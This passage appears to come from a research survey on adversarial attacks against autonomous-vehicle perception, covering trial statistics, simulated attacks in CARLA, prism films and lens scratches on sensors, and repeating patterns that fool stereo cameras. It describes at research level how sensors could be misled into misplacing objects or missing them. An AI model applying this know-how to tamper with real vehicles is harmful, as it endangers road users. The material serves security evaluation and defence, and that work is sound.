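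Tests of complete cars rarely come close to these numbers. Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated each combination of car, sign and attack three times, and every combination either always failed or always succeeded. Three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 per cent, and three successes with one as low as 37 per cent. These bounds can be calculated even when results do not vary, although Wang and colleagues argue that the lack of variation prevented them from calculating statistical significance for a single combination. They had a good practical reason to stop at three, because thirty repeats would have taken at least ten hours and the light would have changed completely in that time.

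*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests with ten passes per scenario. Ten successes out of ten would put the lower bound on the success rate at 74 per cent. Between passes, the testers drove away and cleared the car's memory of the sign so that one success could not carry over into the next trial.

Video frames are a tempting way to get more trials, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a team records m frames on each drive, and the results of any two frames from the same drive have a correlation of ρ, then N frames are worth only about

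N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 drives of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 frames are worth about 40. If the correlation is 1, they are worth 20, one for each drive.

Chance also affects the comparison with a control. Suppose a car misses a sign in five of 20 runs with a sticker and in one of 20 without it, an attack gain of 20 percentage points. Even if the sticker had no effect and the six misses fell at random among the 40 runs, at least five would land in the sticker group about 9 per cent of the time.

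This analysis assumes that the team reports every trial. The researchers who tested patches on cardboard figures also ran physical tests against detectors they had not designed the patches for. They left out the results because the patches worked too poorly, although a manufacturer would have found that failure informative.

### Finding the cause

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) distinguishes between detecting a fault, which only requires noticing that something has gone wrong, and identifying it, which requires the tester to determine which part of the system failed and how.

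One method is to replace a stage's output with the correct result. If a car does not brake for a pedestrian, the team can bypass the detector and give the tracking software the pedestrian's true position. If the car now brakes, the problem arose in the detector or before it. If it still doesn't brake, something later in the chain is also at fault. The team can repeat this with the tracker and the planner.

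When researchers can't inspect a car's internal processing, they can sometimes design a scene that distinguishes between two explanations for its reactions. After most of the attacks on their four cars failed, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed each car an ordinary sign for a few seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still reacted as if the sign were there, which showed that they had stored it.

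Another method is to change one thing in the software and replay recorded sensor data through it. Because the input is identical each time, any difference in the output must come from the change or from randomness in the software. But the recording stays the same whatever the software does, so if the altered software brakes earlier, the next images will still come from a car that kept going.

Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using their videos only to measure how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then gave the simulated car correct detections and randomly deleted some to match the measured rates. This let them trace why the car kept stopping despite the attacks. At 30 miles per hour, it needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the attacked detector, YOLO v3, still found the sign in 90 per cent of frames, so the tracker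 had registered it in time. However, the random deletions may have made the attacks look weaker than they were, because real misses often come in a row and a tracker can bridge scattered gaps more easily than a long one.

Comparing sensors also helps narrow down the cause. If the camera detects an empty road and the LiDAR detects an obstacle, at least one of them is wrong. The team knows which because it set up the scene, whereas a car in traffic has no known scene to check against. Even when the sensors agree, there may be an error, as the fake laser points placed in line with a real object showed.

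If the evidence points to the AI model, researchers often compute a saliency map, an image of the regions that most influenced the model's decision. A simple version displays the gradient, here the derivative of the score y for the chosen label with respect to each pixel x:

m = ∂y/∂x.

The map can mislead about which parts of an image affected the model's output. Bayzidi and colleagues placed stickers on the peaks of such maps and compared them with stickers placed by trial and error, where they tried 100 random positions for each sticker and kept the most damaging one. The trial-and-error stickers did more damage for all five kinds of sign, although both methods covered about the same area. The search had an advantage because it measured the damage directly, but the map-based stickers should have come closer if the maps reliably marked the regions that mattered.

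A map based on derivatives can miss features that a model relies on, because derivatives describe the effect of tiny changes and a sticker makes a large one. Suppose a model recognises a stop sign by its shape a and its lettering b, each of which is 1 when fully visible and 0 when covered, and the score is the smaller of 1 and a + b. With an intact sign, a + b is 2, so a tiny change to either feature leaves the score at 1. Both derivatives are zero and the map is blank, even though covering both features would reduce the score to zero.

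Saliency maps also require access to the model's inner workings. If the team can't access a car's model, the closest substitute is to cover one part of the sign at a time and drive past again, which takes many runs. Both methods show which part of the sign affects the system, but the team still has to explain why. Bayzidi and colleagues concluded from their search that 30 km/h signs were especially vulnerable because only the digit 3 distinguishes them from signs such as 20 or 80. The stop sign, which has both its lettering and its unusual shape to identify it, was the most robust of the five.

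### Kinds of reaction

The causes matter partly because the same attack can lead to very different reactions.

| Reaction | Example | What the driver notices |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The camera does not detect a stop sign | Nothing, until the car fails to stop |
| Invented object | Fake laser returns look like an obstacle | Perhaps braking for no visible reason |
| Wrong class | The car reads a stop sign as a speed limit | Perhaps a wrong symbol |
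| Wrong position | A pedestrian appears ten metres too far away | Nothing, until the car brakes late |
| Delay | The car detects a pedestrian a second late | Late braking |
| Shutdown | The assistance system switches off | Usually a message |
| Correct alarm | The car reports that something is blinding its camera | A warning |

*An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017), which covers ordinary software, calls a failure silent if the system does not detect it and users cannot recognise it without special knowledge, and signalled if the system detects and reports it. In perception systems, missed objects and wrong positions are usually silent at first. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) describes the same problem in roadside sensors, which may keep sending corrupted data on schedule or send data at the wrong time without warning.

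A silent error is generally worse than a reported fault. After a warning, the driver can take over or the car can slow down, but a driver who gets no warning has no reason to intervene until the car does something odd, and by then it may be too late.

A perception system can fail to detect that it is degraded even without an attacker. The American road safety regulator NHTSA has investigated crashes in sun glare, fog and similar conditions involving FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as a failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately. In March 2026, NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation, which covered an estimated 2.4 million cars, and moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* still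 calls the failure "potential" and asks Tesla about its design and testing.

Faults that the system reports can also cause harm. An attacker who wants to stop a delivery robot or block a road could do so by causing a false alarm or a shutdown. Drivers may also learn to ignore frequent alarms. A laboratory should therefore count each kind of reaction separately. If 20 trials produce five silent errors, ten shutdowns and five normal runs, an attacker who wants the robot to hit something has succeeded at most five times, while one who only wants it to stop has succeeded at least ten times.

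## Attacks simulated entirely in software

A computer can simulate hundreds of drives past a doctored sign overnight, but few teams could run that many trials with a real car. Some teams alter data recorded by real sensors, while others render an artificial world and drive a simulated car through it.

### Altering recorded data

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested whether an attacker could make a camera and a LiDAR both register the same nonexistent object. In their scenario, the attacker stands near the road, projects an infrared pattern for the camera and injects false returns into the LiDAR. Khan and Hasan simulated this without building either device. They edited scenes from KITTI, a public collection of camera and LiDAR recordings from real drives, to look as they would after a successful attack.

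They collected cars and pedestrians from other recordings. For each test scene, they chose a plausible spot 20 to 40 metres ahead and added a matching cluster of laser points there. They used the known positions of the two sensors to calculate which pixels showed that spot, and pasted a picture of the object over them. They then ran the edited scene through a detector based on PointPillars, a widely used model for finding objects in laser data. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

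The detector accepted 176 of the 200 false cars and 166 of the 200 false pedestrians, a total of 342 out of 400 (85.5 per cent). The accepted cars had an average confidence of 0.75, but at least half of the accepted pedestrians only just passed, with scores of 0.56 or less. A threshold of 0.6 would have rejected those pedestrians.

This is weaker evidence about sensor fusion than it seems. Khan and Hasan do not report what happened when they altered only the image or only the laser points. The original PointPillars works from laser points alone, so the false points may have been enough to fool the detector. They also do not report how often the detector finds real cars and pedestrians at the same distances. A good detector ought to find most objects copied from real recordings, and 85.5 per cent may be close to its ordinary detection rate.

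The experiment also does not show whether anyone could produce such data on a road. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review that presents the same attack with one example scene, lists several obstacles. Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so an invisible pattern would need a very powerful laser, which might saturate the image sensor. The two false signals would also have to occur within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. At 50 km/h, a gap of 50 milliseconds could place the two signals for a false pedestrian 70 centimetres apart.

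### Rendering an artificial world

Recorded data cannot show whether a car would have braked for the false pedestrian, so researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what its sensors detect next. Many teams use CARLA, a free driving simulator built on a video-game engine. *Demo* (Lan, Choong and colleagues, 2024) presents a CARLA toolkit that divides such a test into five steps. The software sets the weather and surroundings, computes an adversarial pattern, puts it on an object in the simulated world, runs the detector and scores the result.

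Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, used CARLA to measure how a camouflaged stop sign affects braking. They gave the simulated sign five patterns inspired by earlier research. The detector scored 75 per cent on the clean sign and less on every altered one. The team used the most damaging pattern in the driving test. The car accelerated to 85 km/h before the sign came into range and held that speed until the detector's confidence passed a threshold, then braked with constant force.

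The car stopped about 4 metres before the clean sign and about 10 metres past the altered one. If the speed and braking force were the same in both runs, the difference of 14.6 metres is the extra distance the car covered before it began to brake, which at 85 km/h is a delay of about 0.6 seconds.

The harm depended on the speed. Even at 1 g, about as hard as an ordinary car can brake, stopping from 85 km/h takes 28 metres, so the car must have begun to brake at least 18 metres before the altered sign. From 50 km/h, the same braking takes only 10 metres, so the car would have stopped in time. The team reports just one stopping position for each case, so it is unclear how much the result varies between runs.

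Two changes each made the car stop before the altered sign. In the first, the software used the sign's apparent height to estimate its distance and braked as hard as necessary, which stopped the car 7 metres before the sign. The detector was still as easy to fool, but a late detection was less dangerous. In the second, a side camera triggered full braking, and the car stopped 3 metres before the sign.

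Researchers can also test an attack on both recorded data and a rendered world. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) covers cars that share what their sensors detect. The researchers first tested their attack on recorded traffic, then repeated it in the CARLA simulator with a car that could react. A car that falsified position data by at most half a metre could make another brake on a clear road or drive into a stopped vehicle. The CARLA runs showed that the errors measured on recordings could change how a car drove.

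### Attacks on end-to-end driving models

End-to-end driving models learn to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands, so they have no separate sign recogniser or tracker to attack. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre CARLA route with heavy traffic. Both models combine cameras with LiDAR, but the team disturbed only the camera images.

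One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference. A third inserted ghost objects into the image data, which would require access to the software. The simulation ran at 20 frames per second, and the team disturbed every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

CARLA's driving score is

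driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty.

The penalty starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle, 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian and 0.7 for each red light the car runs. A car that completes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6² = 36.

| Disturbance of the camera images | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
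| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Strong interference, every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong interference, every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Under constant blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65 per cent of the route, while Interfuser got only 9 per cent of the way. Even blurring fewer than two frames per second led to two collisions for Transfuser. However, a real attacker would have to blur all the car's cameras at once and keep doing so as the car drove.

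The interference results are much harder to interpret. Interfuser scored higher with strong interference in every eleventh frame than with none, partly because without an attack it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the stripes happen to cover something important. They also note that one slightly different command can change the traffic for the rest of the drive. The scores look like the results of single runs, since 36 is exactly the score for two collisions. Simulation makes it easy to repeat runs, and without repeated runs we can't separate the effect of the interference from chance.

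The team also built a detector that compares overlapping camera views and successive frames to recognise the disturbances. It classified 4,450 test samples with 100 per cent accuracy. But the team had trained it on the same three simulated disturbances and did not test it against an adaptive attack.

Other parts of the software can cancel out a model's error. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on three unmodified driving programs from a public CARLA competition. Patches designed to stop the car often worked on more than one program. Making the car steer wrongly was harder and required more tailoring. Two of the programs had a rule that steered the car towards the next GPS waypoint if the AI model's path pointed too far from it. Some patches therefore affected the model's output but not the car's behaviour.

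### Patches that change from frame to frame

The way a team adds a pattern to the simulated world can also distort the result. In many earlier evaluations, the simulator rendered a plain coloured rectangle, and other software pasted the pattern over it in the finished images. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, point out that this software has to locate the rectangle's corners again in every frame. An error of a couple of pixels can greatly change how the pattern looks, whereas a printed pattern stays the same between frames. They argue that this inconsistency makes attacks look stronger and defences weaker than they are. Pasted patterns also don't respond properly to the lighting in the scene.

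Phute and colleagues illustrate this fault but do not measure its effect. Random distortion could also spoil a computed pattern, so the bias may not always favour the attacker. Yuan and Zhang compared pasted patches with photographs of real ones. Pasting could predict high success rates at close range and steep angles, where the real patches almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang also reconstructed each scene in three dimensions and embedded the patch in it. Over all views, the results from the reconstructions were 99.3 per cent consistent with the success rates measured from photographs, against 93.5 per cent for pasting.

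ALLUDE makes the pattern part of the object's surface before rendering, so perspective, light and weather affect it like everything else in the scene. Its developers sampled 100 of 5,400 combinations of object, weather, camera movement, detector and method of computing the pattern. They excluded 14 in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. Of the remaining 86 attacks, 40 succeeded, meaning that they reduced average precision to below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. All eight attacks on traffic lights succeeded, but only one of ten on pedestrians and none of ten on fire hydrants. The success rate was 78 per cent with a fixed, raised camera and 20 per cent with a camera flying past.

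The team also tried three published camouflage patterns on a simulated car. The strongest, RAUCA, reduced average precision to zero in all nine weather conditions when the camera stayed in one raised position. When the camera flew past or circled the car, average precision rose to between 0.49 and 0.59.

Random noise on the bodywork, used as a control, reduced average precision to 0.10 or less in five of the nine weather conditions, including night and heavy fog. CAMOU, an older published pattern, did so in only four. Without the control, CAMOU would have looked like an effective attack at night. This does not contradict CAMOU's original results, because its designers optimised it for a different detector.

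### The review of 48 studies

These problems matter more if few researchers check their simulations against real tests. Khan and colleagues found 124 candidate papers on attacks against the perception systems of autonomous vehicles and kept 48, published between 2019 and 2025. They classified each paper by the sensor attacked, the stage of processing, the attacker's goal and knowledge, and whether the attacker manipulated the scene or the sensor. They also recorded where the test took place and whether the paper proposed sensor fusion as a defence. They identified 20 methods of attack in these papers.

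Only seven papers attacked systems that use sensor fusion, while 16 recommended fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

According to the review, only 15 of the 48 papers include real-world tests, and even fewer cover varied weather and lighting. The review's summary table seems to list real-world conditions for more papers, so the count may follow a stricter standard. The evaluations were also short and measured immediate effects, such as a missed sign. None tested whether an attack could slowly degrade a system, for instance by corrupting the LiDAR's calibration a little at a time.

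Khan and colleagues say physical tests are scarce partly because they require a closed track, safety drivers and expensive cars. Simulators cannot yet fully replace these tests because their developers built them to improve driving software rather than to study attacks. Simulating an infrared attack realistically, for example, would require a model of how the laser saturates the image sensor and how weather weakens the beam. The reviewers recommend more track tests or hardware-in-the-loop tests, which feed artificial scenes to the real device on a bench.

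### How closely simulation matches reality

In simulation, a team can run the same approach with and without a patch, read every internal score and let the car crash repeatedly without hurting anyone. But the results apply to real cars only if the simulated light, print and sensors behave enough like real ones.

Printing an adversarial patch can remove most of its effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches added digitally lowered object detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66. Printed versions lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the original drop. Printing had changed the colour of nearly every pixel, and noise in the camera images varied from moment to moment.

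The machine's mechanics can also weaken an attack. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a large gap between simulated and physical attacks on robots. In simulation, a wrong decision led almost directly to a wrong movement. The real robot smoothed its movements, which partly compensated for bad decisions, and its camera images contained more clutter, noise and blur.

Simulation can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of their patches, so they allowed for this when they computed the patterns. A team that did not allow for it might conclude that a dangerous patch was harmless.

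Checking a simulation takes many physical trials. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) compares simulated and printed patterns viewed from almost directly above, as a drone would see them. The simulation gave a success rate of 12.1 per cent, while the physical trials could only rule out rates above 13.3 per cent. The physical trials were consistent with the simulated rate but also with a rate close to zero, so the sample was too small to show whether the simulation had overstated the attack's success rate.

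## Laboratory attacks that tamper with the sensor

Testing a single real sensor removes some of the doubt about simulated light, because an actual camera or LiDAR records the attack. In one group of these tests, researchers cover or damage the sensor's optics but leave the scene, the electronics and the software unchanged.

Earlier teams put translucent printed stickers on camera lenses to make AI models misread pictures. In *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023), researchers held a transparent display in front of the sensor, which let them change the pattern. In both cases, the researchers computed the pattern to exploit a weakness in an AI model. In 2026, researchers in Munich tested a film that needs no such computation because it changes the direction from which light seems to come.

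### The Munich film experiments

Marco Calipari of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and five co-authors presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at VehicleSec, a vehicle security symposium, in August 2026. The paper won a best paper award, according to the TUM profile page *M.Sc. Marco Calipari*.

Netzwoche's *Kameras und Sensoren in autonomen Fahrzeugen bieten Angriffsfläche* (2026) reports that the researchers stuck a polycarbonate film with microscopic prisms on a camera. The prisms are tiny wedges of clear material that together bend light by 20 degrees, as a single large wedge would, so objects appear further left or right than they are. The car still recognises the objects but misjudges their position. The attack also works on LiDAR, according to Laskov's *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026).

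Netzwoche gives no measured position errors and describes a car drifting into oncoming traffic only as a possible result. The approximate size of the error can still be calculated from the angle.

### How far an object moves

A camera's software works out an object's direction from where its light lands on the image sensor, on the assumption that the light travelled in a straight line. With the film in place, light from an object straight ahead arrives as if from 20 degrees to one side. If the software gets the distance d right, it places the object to the side by

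d × sin 20° ≈ 0.34 d.

| True distance, straight ahead | Apparent position to the side | Apparent distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.7 m | 4.7 m |
| 10 m | 3.4 m | 9.4 m |
| 20 m | 6.8 m | 18.8 m |
| 40 m | 13.7 m | 37.6 m |

At 10 metres, the error is roughly a lane's width. The formula suits LiDAR well. A laser pulse bends on its way out through the film, hits an object and returns along the same path. Its travel time gives almost exactly the right distance, but the sensor assigns the object to the direction in which it fired the pulse. A single camera has to estimate distance from the image, so any error in that estimate adds to the error from the film. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) misled LiDAR with mirrors, which also redirect the pulses but stand in the scene instead of on the sensor.

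A film that covers the whole lens shifts everything in the image together. The vehicle ahead still appears to be in its lane, but the lane seems to lead off to one side. Suppose a car steers by its camera alone, always towards a point in the middle of its lane L metres ahead. It stops turning only when that point appears straight ahead, when the point is really 20 degrees to one side. The car therefore settles on a course parallel to its lane but L × sin 20° away from the middle of it, which is 3.4 metres if L is 10 metres. With a film that makes objects appear further left, the car drives too far left, which in most countries means towards oncoming traffic. Real driving software uses more information than one point, so this calculation shows only how such a drift could happen.

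The film also shifts the camera's field of view. A camera that normally covers 30 degrees on either side would cover 10 degrees on one side and 50 on the other, so it would miss a pedestrian stepping off the kerb at 20 degrees on the narrow side.

### Why a confident detection can be worse than a blocked camera

Suppose an emergency braking system brakes only for objects that appear within 1.5 metres of the middle of the car's path. With the film, a pedestrian straight ahead appears outside this strip until the car is 1.5 / sin 20° = 4.4 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 10 metres to stop even with full braking, so it would hit the pedestrian at about 37 km/h. The car might also brake hard for somebody on the pavement who appears to be straight ahead.

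A car can easily detect and report a blocked camera, but its software is much less likely to detect the film. A detector's confidence score measures how much something looks like a pedestrian, so shifting a pedestrian's apparent position changes the score little. Tracking software can discard intermittent errors, but the film causes the same error in every frame. Coloured fringes in a camera image might reveal the film, because a prism bends blue light slightly more than red, but a single-wavelength LiDAR would not record any fringes.

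Comparing the camera with the LiDAR would reveal a film on the camera alone. The LiDAR would place the pedestrian straight ahead and the camera would place them 3.4 metres to the side, a gap far larger than ordinary measurement error. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) reports that attacks on the camera alone have limited effect in vehicles with several sensors, and treats the LiDAR as the critical sensor to protect. A film on the LiDAR alone would also make the two sensors disagree, but the car might trust the wrong one unless it had a third source to check against, such as radar or a map.

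Matching films on both sensors would defeat the comparison, since the camera and the LiDAR would give the same wrong position. The films would have to match closely, because a difference of 3 degrees would put the two positions a metre apart at a distance of 20 metres.

A car with only cameras can compare the picture with its own movement. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects seem to spread out from the point it is heading for. Through the film, that point would appear 20 degrees off centre, which the car could notice if its software checked. The Munich researchers are working on ways for cars to detect tampering and stop safely. TUM's *Protecting autonomous vehicles against cyberattacks* (2026) describes such protection as the purpose of their attacks.

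### How a scratch changes the estimated distance

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, by a team at Clemson University, studies scratches on the front lens or its protective cover. Unlike a film, which distorts every picture, these scratches need a small, bright light, such as a headlight, to have an effect. A scratch scatters some of the light into a long, blurred streak. The scratch itself is too close to be in focus, so it does not show up as a thin line.

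The position of the streak depends on both the scratch and the light. Let r be the position of the light in the picture, q a point on the line along which the scratch projects, and s a vector of length 1 along that line. The centre of the streak is the point on the line closest to the light:

c = q + ((r − q) · s) s.

The attacker chooses the line by making the scratch, but the traffic determines where along the line the streak appears. A light far from the line produces a faint streak, and a streak from another vehicle's headlights moves with that vehicle.

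AI models estimate distance from a single picture using clues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. A streak in the picture changes these clues. The researchers searched for scratches that would make a vehicle seem closer or farther away. Each search required only the model's outputs for about 100 trial scratches, without access to its gradients.

### Results with simulated scratches

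The team first drew artificial streaks into 892 pictures from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. It measured the relative error

(estimated distance − true distance) / true distance

with and without the scratches. The table gives the average error at night for three models that estimate distance from a single picture, and the percentage points that each kind of scratch added.

| Model | Error without a scratch | Random scratches | Scratches designed to make vehicles seem closer | Scratches designed to make vehicles seem farther away |
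|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −11.2% | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all | +13.9% | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | +2.9% | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

The largest shifts differ in size from the resulting errors because md4all's night-time estimates were already inaccurate without a scratch. At night, it placed a vehicle 20 metres away at 22.8 metres on average. The "closer" scratches reduced the estimate to 16.3 metres. Part of this shift cancelled out the existing error, so the resulting error was about 19 per cent. The "farther" scratches increased the estimate to 27.4 metres.

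Random scratches served as the control. They had much less effect than the most effective designed scratches, but still shifted MonoDepth2's depth estimates by almost 8 points. A scratch designed to make objects seem farther away to that model shifted its estimates only slightly more, in the opposite direction. Ordinary wear may therefore be worth testing even if nobody attacks the camera.

An attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which vehicles the car will meet. On new scenes with vehicles in similar positions, the team's scratches kept 24 to 92 per cent of their effect, depending on the model, the time of day and the intended direction. The scratches had less effect on three models that detect vehicles as three-dimensional objects, shifting the average distance by at most 8.5 points. The team thinks these models resist better because they use the typical sizes of vehicles.

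An attacker who doesn't know the model and guesses wrong can still cause errors, but has little control over which kind. Scratches designed for md4all shifted MonoDepth2's estimates by 19 points in the same direction, but pushed DCPI-Depth's estimates the opposite way. Scratches designed for the distance-estimating models also made the three detectors miss between 13 and 52 per cent of the vehicles they had found before.

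The film does not depend on the model in this way. It produces a normal view in a slightly different direction, so retraining the AI model on more pictures would not enable it to detect that the direction is wrong.

### Results with real cameras

For the physical tests, the researchers mounted two cameras one above the other and put a clear cover on each, one scratched and one clean. They used scratches designed on nuScenes images, without adjusting them to the new site. The target was a white SUV beside a car park. The researchers had no LiDAR there, so they compared the two cameras' estimates. This comparison measures the effect of the scratch but not the total error.

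In the first test, the SUV stood still while the angle of the light varied. The largest reported shifts in its apparent distance were 10.7 per cent closer by day and 16.9 per cent farther away at night. When the headlights pointed straight at the cameras, the detector missed the SUV in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6 per cent of frames from the clean one. With the headlights on high beam, it missed the SUV in every frame from both cameras. Without the clean camera for comparison, the team might have attributed the effect of ordinary glare to the scratch.

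The SUV then drove towards the cameras. The scratch had the most effect when the vehicle was between 15 and 30 metres away. In the strongest case, md4all's estimate rose from about 20 metres to about 26. With the headlights off, the same scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2 per cent. When the team ran the test with two clean covers, the cameras' estimates agreed to within about 1.5 per cent by day, but at night they differed by 3.3 per cent with one model and 5.7 per cent with the other. A night-time shift of that size would therefore be weak evidence that the scratch had an effect.

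The team did not connect its cameras to a car, so it measured only the effects on the models' output. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, a vehicle passes through the affected range in about 1.1 seconds. A car that overestimates the distance at 20 metres may estimate it correctly again at 15, which leaves room for an emergency stop from 50 km/h but might not at higher speeds. At night, the scratch mainly affects images of vehicles whose headlights face the camera, such as oncoming ones. By day, sunlight reflected from a vehicle's body can also cause a streak.

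A second camera did not solve the problem. The researchers put a scratched cover over one half of a commercial stereo camera, which measures distance from the shift between two images. In the affected part of the picture, the camera reported a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away. Since distance is inversely proportional to the shift, the software must have found a shift about ten times too large. A robot using this camera might stop for an obstacle that does not exist. The demonstration used only one scene, so it does not show how often such an error would occur.

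The team also tried several defences on the simulated streaks. Two programs for removing lens flare removed more than half of the shift by day. At night, they reduced md4all's 23-point "farther" shift only to 21.5 and 19.6 points, and one of them also erased real headlights. Processing a picture took about 50 milliseconds with one program and 170 with the other, compared with 15 without them. At 50 km/h, a car using the slower program would travel about 2 metres further before it could react.

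Adversarial training did little better. The researchers trained md4all on pictures with random scratches and then designed new scratches against the retrained model. At night, these still shifted its estimates 33.5 points closer or 20.2 points farther away. The retrained model also made larger errors at night when there was no scratch.

### How realistic is an attacker who touches the car?

Both attacks require someone to reach the sensor, so an attacker with access only to the road cannot carry them out. The attacker does not need to open the car, however, because cameras and LiDAR are accessible from outside, as Laskov points out. He also doubts that many owners check them for tape. Front cameras are less accessible in the many cars that have them behind the windscreen. The Clemson team did not test scratches on windscreens, whose curvature, coatings and distance from the camera could change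 the streak. Its results apply to exposed cameras and those behind a cover close to the lens.

An attacker using the film must know which way it bends light but needs no information about the AI model. Designing a scratch requires approximate details of the camera and a similar model to practise on. The scratch does not have to be made with great precision, since in simulations with MonoDepth2, scratches 5 degrees off the planned angle kept at least 76 per cent of their effect.

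Either alteration can stay on one car for many journeys, so the attacks are better suited to harming a particular person or vehicle than to causing widespread disruption.

The attacker has little control over when the error occurs. A film acts all the time, so a robotaxi might behave oddly while it was still moving slowly in the depot. In a private car, the error might go unnoticed until the driver switched on the assistance system on a motorway. A scratch is harder to discover because the streak it causes looks like flare from a worn lens. After a crash, investigators could remove and examine a film, but they would struggle to prove that somebody had made a scratch on purpose.

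Anyone standing next to a parked car could damage its tyres with less preparation, so tampering with a sensor makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants the crash to look like a fault in the car. Such attackers seem to be rare. In the VehicleSec keynote, André Weimerskirch of the security company Block Harbor attributed confirmed security incidents in the car industry largely to theft and chip tuning (altering a car's engine software), according to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). Thieves and tuners often have physical access to cars too, but they have no reason to make a car misjudge where things are.

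## Laboratory attacks with light, heat and patterns

An attacker who uses a film or a scratch needs physical access to the sensor. Other researchers have misled sensors from a distance with projected patterns, pulsed light, heat lamps and mirrors.

### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

A stereo camera calculates an object's distance from its shift between two images. If the two cameras are B metres apart, each has a focal length of f pixels and the object shifts by s pixels, the distance is

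Z = f × B / s.

For a hypothetical camera with f = 1,000 and B = 0.12, f × B is 120, so a shift of 12 pixels means a distance of 10 metres and a shift of 4 pixels means 30 metres. Errors in the shift matter more at long range. If the software measures the shift as one pixel too small, it overestimates the distance by 0.9 metres for an object 10 metres away and by 10 metres for an object 30 metres away.

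To find the shift, the software compares a small patch of one image with patches along the same row of the other and picks the best match. According to *DoubleStar* (2021), such software matches similar shapes and colours without any higher-level understanding of the scene. That earlier attack used two strong lights aimed at a stereo camera. The software mistook the two lights for a single object and reported an obstacle close to the camera.

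Stripes can cause the same kind of confusion without a lamp. If they repeat every p pixels, a patch that matches at a shift of s also matches at s + p and s − p, and in perfect images all three would match equally well. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the weakness to the way cameras divide a scene into pixels and to their calibration, which can influence the matching.

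Matching by whole pixels can make a wrong match look better than the right one. As a simplified example, suppose the software tries only whole-pixel shifts, and the true shift is 12.3 pixels, which corresponds to a distance of 9.8 metres. If the stripes repeat every 4.3 pixels, they line up exactly at a shift of 8, while the closest whole number to the true shift, 12, is off by 0.3. The software therefore chooses 8 and reports 15 metres. If the stripes repeat every 4.7 pixels, they line up exactly at 17, and the object seems to be only 7.1 metres away. Software that works in fractions of a pixel often refines only the best whole-pixel match, after it has already chosen the wrong stripe.

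Bhupathiraju and colleagues could finely control the false distance using simple repeating patterns, without machine learning. They tested the attack on two widely used matching algorithms (BM and SGBM), three deep-learning models, a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. With the ZED2, the largest errors made obstacles appear 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

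In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida. The perception system then estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving program. At 20 frames per second, the error lasts ten frames, so tracking software is less likely to discard it. The team also ran the attack in the CARLA simulator at speeds of up to 40 km/h, at which a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second.

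Braking for no reason mainly endangers the vehicles behind. An obstacle that appears too far away is probably more dangerous, but that error would usually have to last longer to cause harm, because the car could still brake if the software corrected its estimate in time.

A small pattern in the right place can cause a perception error, even if nobody put it there on purpose. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that "these things can also happen naturally", for instance when a robot approaches a fence with regular slats. A manufacturer would therefore need to know how often ordinary fences, shutters and railings cause such errors, as well as how large an error an attacker can produce.

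### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many high dynamic range (HDR) cameras take several exposures one after another and merge them. The merging software assumes that the lighting does not change between exposures.

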